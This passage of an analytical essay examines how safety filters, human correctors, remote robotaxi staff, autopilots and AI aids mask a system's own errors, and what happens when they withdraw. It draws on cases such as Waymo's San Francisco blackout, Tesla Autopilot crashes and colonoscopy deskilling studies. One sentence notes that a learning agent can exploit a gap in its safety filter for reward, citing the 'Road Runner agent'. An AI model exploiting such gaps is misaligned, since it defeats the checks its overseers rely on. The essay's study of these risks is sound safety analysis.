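If the filter is permanent, the agent's dependence on it may be harmless. A developer would then have little reason to care what the agent would do without the filter, and good reason to let it specialise in the task.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this position a mathematical basis. They define a perfect filter by two properties. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter executes an action that leaves it possible to stay safe forever. And if the proposed action already meets that condition, the filter does not change it. Their theorem states that the best achievable long-run reward behind such a filter equals the best that any always-safe policy could achieve. A policy here is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In symbols, for every state s from which the agent can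 stay safe,

V*_filtered(s) = V*_safe(s)

A perfect filter never changes the actions of a policy that is always safe, so such a policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best reward behind the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy. It cannot be higher, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy. A learning algorithm can thus ignore safety, maximize reward behind the filter, and lose no reward in the long run.

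The theorem applies to the policy and filter together. For the robot near the wall, proposing 2 metres a second is exactly as good behind the filter as proposing 0.5, so a policy that would crash immediately without the filter can count as optimal.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated car. With a filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow, the car had no safety violations in training and scored at least as well as cars trained by other methods. With a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety, the car had some violations, but fewer than with the other methods.

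*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two players. In the main experiment, two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers train each policy with the filter it will have when deployed, so that it learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids proposing actions that the filter would override. These policies won 76.5 percent of their games, while no other method won more than 56 percent.

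The same experiments provide the best argument for training and using an agent under the same conditions. Adding the filter to policies trained without one raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the win rate of the best of these policies fell from 68.1 percent to 46.0 percent. The drone trained without a filter had likewise scored 200 with one and 222 without. Some of what looks like dependence is therefore useful adaptation, and an agent trained without a filter can also do worse when one is added.

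*FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter and puts no safety term in the policy's reward. Separate components use stored experience, including earlier unsafe events, to learn what is unsafe, so the policy has no direct incentive to learn about the hazard.

Both theorems assume that the filter is perfect and stays on in use. Learned filters fall short of the first assumption. With the filter on, the policies that Wu and colleagues trained still broke a safety rule in 10 percent of the simulated games. Against a human opponent, a real robot broke one in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for imperfect filters are still an open problem. Imperfection matters because a learner can find a gap that its designers missed, especially if the gap leads to more reward, as the Road Runner agent shows.

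The second assumption can fail even if nobody intends to remove the filter. The central filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used requires every robot's position and proposed action, so a lost data link could disable it. It also takes longer to run as the team grows, which gives operators a practical reason to remove it. With 20 robots, it took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each decision, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

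The argument for a permanent filter is therefore sound only if the filter is reliable or the robot stops safely whenever the filter fails. Otherwise, a developer also needs to know how the policy performs without the filter. Wu and colleagues compared nine methods but did not include their own policy with its filter switched off.

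## People who correct a machine's errors

A safety filter corrects a robot automatically, but in many workplaces people correct the machines. If a clerk retypes the addresses that a scanner has misread, customers' complaints reflect the combined work of the scanner and the clerk, and nobody learns how the scanner would do alone.

### What the visible error rate leaves out

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong, and people catch and fix a share c of those errors. The visible error rate is then

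v = e(1 − c)

Very different machines can have the same visible error rate.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate, e | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors people catch, c | 95% | 50% |
| Visible error rate, v | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors people fix per 1,000 cases | 95 | 5 |
| Visible error rate without the people | 10% | 1% |

Removing the people multiplies the visible error rate by 1 / (1 − c), where c is the fraction of errors they catch. This factor is 20 for A and 2 for B. A is also much more sensitive to a small lapse. If A's staff catch 90 percent of the errors instead of 95, the visible errors double. The same five-point drop raises B's visible error rate only from 0.5 to 0.55 percent.

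The two machines could be successive versions of one product. Suppose A makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and the staff catch all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. An upgrade that removes the obvious errors turns A into B. The machine now makes a tenth as many errors, but customers see no improvement because five errors still reach them. The staff's catch rate falls from 95 to 50 percent, so a manager who looked at it might conclude that they had become careless.

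*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same multiplication to the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system checks people. If a researcher spots 80 percent of the hazards in a laboratory and the AI system spots 70 percent, 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3) are missed by both. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, that share rises to 15 percent. These figures are illustrative and assume that the person and the system miss hazards independently. Radpour warns that their errors become correlated when people defer to wrong answers from the AI.

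Radpour also argues that testing an AI system alone gives a misleading picture of its safety, because what matters in use is how well the person and the system perform together. This resembles the argument for never removing a safety filter. In both cases, the combined result is the right measure only while both parts remain in place.

### Why people don't report what they fix

Saltzer and Kaashoek wanted every module that masks errors to be able to report doing so. People can also report their corrections but often don't. The Sriwijaya crew who matched the thrust levers by hand two days before the accident told nobody about the fault.

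Skill makes the corrections harder to see. Woods and Hollnagel, in their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006), describe a "law of fluency", which holds that experts deal with conflicting demands so smoothly that the job looks easy to an onlooker. Designers then underestimate how much a system's users are compensating for, and accident reviewers may blame the person who failed to compensate that day. The law is a generalisation about how people work and can't be used to calculate how much difficulty a particular smooth operation is hiding.

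Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured something similar. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as a wrong diet in a patient's computer record. The other 166 were problems, in which a nurse couldn't carry out a task as planned, usually because supplies, equipment or information were missing or wrong.

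In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone responsible or looking into the cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem as going further, but only 7 percent of responses qualified. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the people who supplied the linen had no way of knowing they had sent too little, and the other unit now had less.

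The nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, or about 7 percent, coping with such failures. The researchers measured this correction effort by following nurses around. A manager who relied on reports would have heard about very few of the problems.

The nurses worked around problems on their own because they had little spare time and asking for help could make them look incompetent. Of those interviewed, 70 percent believed that their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own. Seven out of nine said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. An article from Harvard University (2002) on Tucker's research reports that the most experienced nurses were especially good at solving these problems, as the law of fluency predicts. But the extra work wears nurses out, and some leave.

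The study did not measure what would happen to patients if the nurses stopped compensating, and some nurses may have reported problems after the observer had gone. About a third of the observation took place in one intensive care unit. However, the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing cannot explain the result.

### A pneumonia model and the care behind its data

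Unrecorded help can also distort the data that a model learns from. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

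Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The doctors were the intermediary, and they were countering a disease rather than a machine's errors. The model had learned

P(death | asthma, usual care)

where usual care for these patients meant intensive care. To decide whom to treat at home, a hospital needs

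P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. The model estimates their risk at 5 percent. If the hospital sends home everyone with an estimated risk below 6 percent, it withdraws the care that made the estimate so low, and deaths among asthmatic patients quadruple. More effective intensive care would make these patients look even safer and strengthen the apparent case for withdrawing it.

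Retraining the model on the new deaths would raise its estimate. The hospital would then restore intensive care, fewer patients would die, and the estimate would begin to fall again. More data would not solve the problem unless the model also accounted for the treatment.

No hospital withdrew care in this way. The most accurate of the original models was a neural network, whose workings nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows each factor's effect separately and lets experts edit it. The asthma pattern appeared again, but now a doctor could see and correct it. The doctor would still have to know how hospitals treated asthmatic patients to recognise that the effect was misleading.

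The explanation rests on medical knowledge, since nobody withheld intensive care to test it. Asthmatic patients may also have sought help sooner because they were used to watching their breathing.

### What remote staff do for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies employ remote staff to help when a car gets into difficulty. At Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, these staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request to a person, whose advice it can use or reject. Tesla's remote staff can do more, including driving a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

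In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars were getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Even if they were always busy, they could give on average about 106 seconds of help per ride, or one hour for every 340 miles. The cars were therefore doing nearly all the driving themselves. But the limit does not show how often the cars needed help, because the same hours could cover a few long requests or many short ones.

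Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Even a count of the cars' requests for help would not give their error rate. A car may request confirmation of a correct choice, so the count could overstate how much the car depends on people. The count could also omit serious errors, because staff who only answer requests cannot correct a mistake the software has not flagged as doubtful.

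People can also add errors. The companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. To allow for such cases, let b be the share of the machine's correct decisions that people turn into errors. The visible error rate becomes

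v = e(1 − c) + b(1 − e)

If machine B's staff wrongly change one in 200 of its correct decisions, the visible error rate rises from 0.5 percent to just under 1 percent, almost the same as with no staff.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

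Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The company detected the first dark traffic lights at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

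Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. A city hearing summary by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more, which fits Waymo's percentage. The summary also lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars operated in the area.

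According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

It is harder to tell how much the remote staff had been hiding. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so most crossings evidently needed no help or received it in time. Waymo also points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. The outage therefore doesn't show that the cars were bad at crossing dark intersections. The hazard was that a car would stay where it was, possibly in a traffic lane, if nobody answered its request for help, and prompt answers had kept this from causing problems.

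Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The cars' design still contributed because it made them depend on remote advice. A car that waits for advice poses little danger on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars can need advice at once when they react to the same event. An average catch rate measured on ordinary days does not reflect this risk. The stopped cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that this is difficult to fix if remote staff handle each car separately.

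Outsiders could not have seen the problem building up. Before the CPUC, the state regulator, adopted its new reporting rules, it noted that companies did not have to submit detailed information about stoppages. The new rules require this information, but Waymo claims its reports are confidential. When officials asked in early January about the December stops, the company at first withheld the number as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

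### What changed in 2026

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Because the alert tracks the requests themselves, the company should learn about a surge before a long queue of waiting cars builds up. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests they send. The cars then depend less on people, but people also check fewer of their decisions, which is safe only if the cars were usually right about the intersections they had been asking about.

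Waymo's fleet has grown by half since February. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts it at 4,488 cars in November. If 70 remote staff were still on duty, there would be one for every 64 cars instead of every 43, though Waymo has probably hired more people. At the city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of staff to cars or say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. Later that month, Senator Edward J. Markey asked federal regulators to investigate remote assistance. His office announced that he was also preparing legislation.

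Waymo's cars caused gridlock in San Francisco again on the Fourth of July. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a series of incidents there in which cars stalled, ran out of battery or needed towing. A congressman responded by proposing federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. The July gridlock suggests that a large fleet can stop for reasons other than dark traffic lights. It isn't evidence that the changes made after the blackout failed, because Pho does not attribute it to slow remote assistance.

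In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had driven into a closed construction area and another had tried to get around police cars controlling traffic. Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, but its corrective measures had not stopped them. Remote staff evidently did not prevent these errors, though Sataua does not report whether the cars had requested help. Waymo is still testing on freeways, but with a specialist behind the wheel.

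Waymo's crash record is better evidence about the cars themselves. Over more than 270 million miles, the company counts 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure reflects the cars and the remote staff together, but the staff do not steer, brake or watch for danger, so they could have prevented few of the crashes that take a quick reaction to avoid. Their help probably hides the cars' tendency to get stuck much more than any tendency to crash.

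### Who checks AI-written code

Programmers who use AI also correct a machine's errors, and many companies now expect them to produce more code at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

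The company reached its goal in April 2026, after ten months. By then, AI wrote about 90 percent of the changes, and reviewers could not keep up. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
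| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent. Since the number of changes also roughly tripled, about nine times as many went without human review. According to Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems," people use an improvement to work faster and do more, so the system ends up at its limit again. Here, the company used the time saved on writing code mostly to produce more code.

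As human review declined, the share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If review had been catching many errors, its decline should have let more through. He and colleagues regard these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The formula helps to judge how strong that evidence is. Suppose human review catches half the errors in the changes it covers, and nothing else catches any. When coverage falls from 89 to 68 percent, the share of errors that get through rises from 55.5 to 66 percent. That increase of about a fifth could easily go unnoticed in a measure as coarse as reversions. If review catches 90 percent, that share nearly doubles, from 20 to 39 percent, which would be harder to overlook. The stable figures therefore count against the idea that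 human review caught almost everything and that nothing replaced it. They are compatible with weaker human review, with automated reviewers that caught the same errors, or with AI that made fewer errors as it improved.

Reversions also reveal only the errors that someone notices and decides to undo. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, service incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and that these problems could build up unobserved. Their data begin when a developer submits a change, so neither the review figures nor the reversions include AI mistakes that the developer fixed before then. The study therefore measures a decline in one layer of human checking, but not how good the AI's code would be without any human checking.

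A company could come closer to measuring its dependence on people by counting the changes that a person had to steer or contribute to. The driverless-car companies refused to give Markey this kind of number. Suppose AI wrote most of a company's code, but people still steered or contributed to 90 percent of the changes. Counting only the AI-written code would then greatly overstate how independently the AI was working.

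Such a figure would measure how often people steered or contributed, however, not how often the AI made errors. Steering includes telling the AI what to build, which a person would have to do even if the AI never made a mistake. A developer who chose between two good designs and one who found a dangerous bug would both count as having helped. Nobody would have steered or contributed to the other 10 percent of changes, but some of those might still contain errors that nobody had found.

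## What happens when the intermediary withdraws

The people, filters and autopilots described so far stopped helping for different reasons. The reason matters because some kinds of withdrawal happen mostly when there is danger, while others are just as likely when there is none.

| Kind of withdrawal | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The hazard outgrows the intermediary's capacity | The autopilot on China Airlines 006 reached its control limit |
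| Loss of sensor data | The intermediary can no longer measure what it controls | The autopilot on Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings |
| Overload | Too many demands arrive at once | Waymo's remote staff fell behind during the San Francisco power cut |
| Shared cause | One event creates the hazard and disables the intermediary | A storm fills a boat with water and cuts the power to its pump |
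| Planned removal | Someone decides to end the help | The Swiss National Bank ended the franc's floor |
| Deliberate interference | Someone disables the intermediary in order to do harm | A burglar switches off an alarm |

The kinds overlap. The San Francisco power cut was both a shared cause and an overload, because it darkened the traffic lights and set off the surge of requests. A planned removal can attract attackers, as one security expert expected when websites bypassed Cloudflare's filter.

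### Why withdrawal and danger coincide

Suppose a hazard is present 0.1 percent of the time. The intermediary withdraws in 50 percent of hazardous periods but in only 0.1 percent of safe ones. In a million periods, 1,000 are hazardous and 500 of those include a withdrawal. The other 999,000 are safe and 999 of them include one. A hazard is therefore present in 500 of the 1,499 withdrawals, or 33 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

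P(hazard | withdrawal) = (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.33

While the intermediary is working, a hazard is present in about one period in 2,000. A hazard is more than 600 times as likely to be present at the moment the intermediary withdraws, so long experience of the quiet periods is a poor guide to what the exposed party will face.

The result depends heavily on how often the intermediary withdraws when nothing is wrong.

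| Share of safe periods with a withdrawal | Chance that a hazard is present at a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A withdrawal is a stronger sign of danger when the intermediary is dependable. If the intermediary withdraws in 1 percent of safe periods, about 95 percent of its withdrawals are harmless, and people may reasonably learn to treat them as a nuisance. They will then be slow to react to the other 5 percent.

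In the last row, the intermediary is equally likely to withdraw in safe and hazardous periods, so its withdrawal gives no information about the hazard. This is true of a planned removal if nobody considers the hazard when choosing the date. The Swiss National Bank did consider the rising cost of holding the floor, so it was most likely to remove the floor when the pressure on the franc was greatest. The link between withdrawal and hazard is even stronger with deliberate interference, because the person who disables the protection also chooses when to do the harm.

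### How little time drivers had in the Autopilot crashes

The exposed party can survive a withdrawal if they have more time to respond than they need. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, compared the time available with the time needed in EA22-002, an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which opened this stage of the investigation, covers 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, including the one at Culver City. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

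Nobody can take over and avoid a crash in that time. However, the drivers could have noticed the danger before the withdrawal. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. According to data from 11 of the crashes, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel, and nine had given no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash.

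Autopilot had therefore put these drivers in danger well before it gave up control, by failing to respond to a stopped vehicle. They had probably come to expect it to respond because it handled ordinary traffic well. The average of less than a second comes only from crashes, so it doesn't measure how often other drivers took over in time.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises the completed investigation, uses a larger sample. In 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in eight. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

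In the middle group, some drivers may have had too little time to stop, since the UN regulation's reference driver needs about 3.5 seconds at 71 mph. But braking would still have reduced the impact speed. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Tesla's requirements for attention. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023.

The investigation also found 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough disengaged the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these crashes, the impact came less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

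### How long a takeover takes

Unlike Autopilot, conditionally automated driving lets the driver do something else, such as watch a video, until the car asks for a handover. The time budget is the time from that request to the expected collision. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so the time budget must also cover the manoeuvre that follows.

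*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. In the largest set of experiments it cites, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were probably professional testers already watching the road.

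Experiments commonly use a time budget of seven seconds. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes like the reference driver's stops within the distance it would otherwise cover in about 2.1 seconds, so the driver can take up to 4.9 seconds to press the pedal. The average driver responds well within this limit, but others have much less margin. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who took over after reading needed 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times had the usual skewed shape, about three in ten took longer than 4.9 seconds. However, that experiment involved no urgent danger, and people generally respond faster when there is one.

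Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested a seven-second time budget with 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft. The car drove at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task. When it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over, the driver had to change lanes around a collision ahead. Each driver did this nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks of varying difficulty. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to crashing. A harder memory task also brought them closer to crashing, but had no clear effect on how hard they braked or steered.

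Drivers did best, and felt most comfortable, when they had about five to six seconds left after taking control. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a time budget of about eight to nine seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten. But every driver in the experiment had the same seven-second budget, so those with more time left had responded faster. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled. An experiment that varied the budget would show whether the extra time itself helps.

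In the Liang review, outcomes improved as the time budget grew beyond what drivers needed, but worsened when it became unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a takeover request long before any visible danger may mistake it for a false alarm, the same problem that harmless withdrawals create.

These experiments probably underestimate how long an ordinary driver would take to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people respond faster if they have already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The Delft drivers had a practice drive and then received each request within a minute of the automation starting, whereas a driver on the road might not have taken over for months.

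Sometimes the automation also withdraws without asking the driver to take over. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and reports that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 percent, so takeover without an alert would take about 2.8 times as long. At that ratio, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would rise to 7.7 seconds, which is more than the seven-second budget. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

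### Air France 447

On the Sriwijaya flight, the autopilot disconnected after compensating for a growing imbalance. Air France 447 also crashed after its autopilot disconnected, but that autopilot had not been compensating for a fault of this kind. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 2:10:05, a few minutes after the captain had left the cockpit to two copilots, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed.

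When the aircraft lost one kind of measurement, the flight control system reacted as its designers intended, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It rejected the data, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators BEA, describes the inconsistency in the speed readings as temporary. The pilots had taken over a working aircraft and had a procedure for unreliable speed readings, but they did not connect the readings with the procedure. Inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. It left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough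 lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

This handover would look successful if judged by takeover time, which the driving studies measure up to the first deliberate input. One of the copilots announced almost immediately that he had the controls, and he began to use them. The crew also had four minutes and 23 seconds, far more time than a driver has. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, and takeover time does not measure that.

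The autopilot may still have hidden how well the pilots could fly without it. According to AVweb, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed. Because the autopilot normally flew at that altitude, nobody had a reason to notice this gap on an ordinary flight. But people can't lose a skill they were never taught, so the accident is weak evidence that automation makes skills decline.

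### Does an AI aid make doctors worse without it?

Better evidence of decline requires measuring how well the same people perform unassisted before and after they get an aid. A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, provides such evidence. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and some clinics use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

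Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was switched on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

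| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

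The rate for assisted examinations complicates this explanation. The AI appeared to add 2.9 points compared with unassisted examinations in the same months, but the assisted rate was still 3.1 points below the doctors' original rate. The doctors' skill may have fallen, with the AI making up only half the loss. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower both rates. The 3.1-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

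The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients in the main comparison were having the examination, so they could only partly adjust for any such change. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

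Detection of the most dangerous growths did not clearly fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per unassisted examination in both periods. Two of the centres started with high detection rates and had the largest falls, which would be expected if their early results had been unusually good by chance.

Outside experts criticised the study's conclusions. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that time trends, seasons and changes in patients could all explain the result. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the effect but called it "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors practise less of what the tool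 does reliably and focus elsewhere, which is unsafe only if their institution fails to preserve the skills they need without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### A Norwegian trial finds no decline

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

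| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, below that interval, so a fall that large is unlikely here. The data are still compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent.

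The two studies measure slightly different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the aid is gone. That would be reassuring if the aid were removed permanently, but less so if people used it every day and it sometimes failed.

Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have offset a loss. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase.

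Trainees may even learn from an aid. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who trained with AI later did better in independent examinations than those who trained conventionally.

### Experiments that remove AI without warning

Neither colonoscopy study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without an aid. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used random assignment with members of the public in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of them and skipped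 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

This comparison excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. A second experiment instead excluded people who could not do fractions, using a test given before the AI was available. Of the 585 participants who remained, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others 77 percent. The gap was 6 points instead of 17, so the flawed check had probably inflated the first result. The difference in skipped problems was too small to rule out chance.

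How people used the assistant seems to matter. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. People chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. The session took about 15 minutes, and correct answers earned no extra pay. The study shows the effect of missing some practice, and perhaps of losing patience, but it is much weaker evidence about skills built up over years.

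Other results are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. People's performance with AI also systematically overstated how well they did without it, which is more relevant to masking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several other studies. In one, unrestricted AI made school students worse at mathematics afterwards, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this. Another found no later loss of skill.

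### When masking is worse than no help

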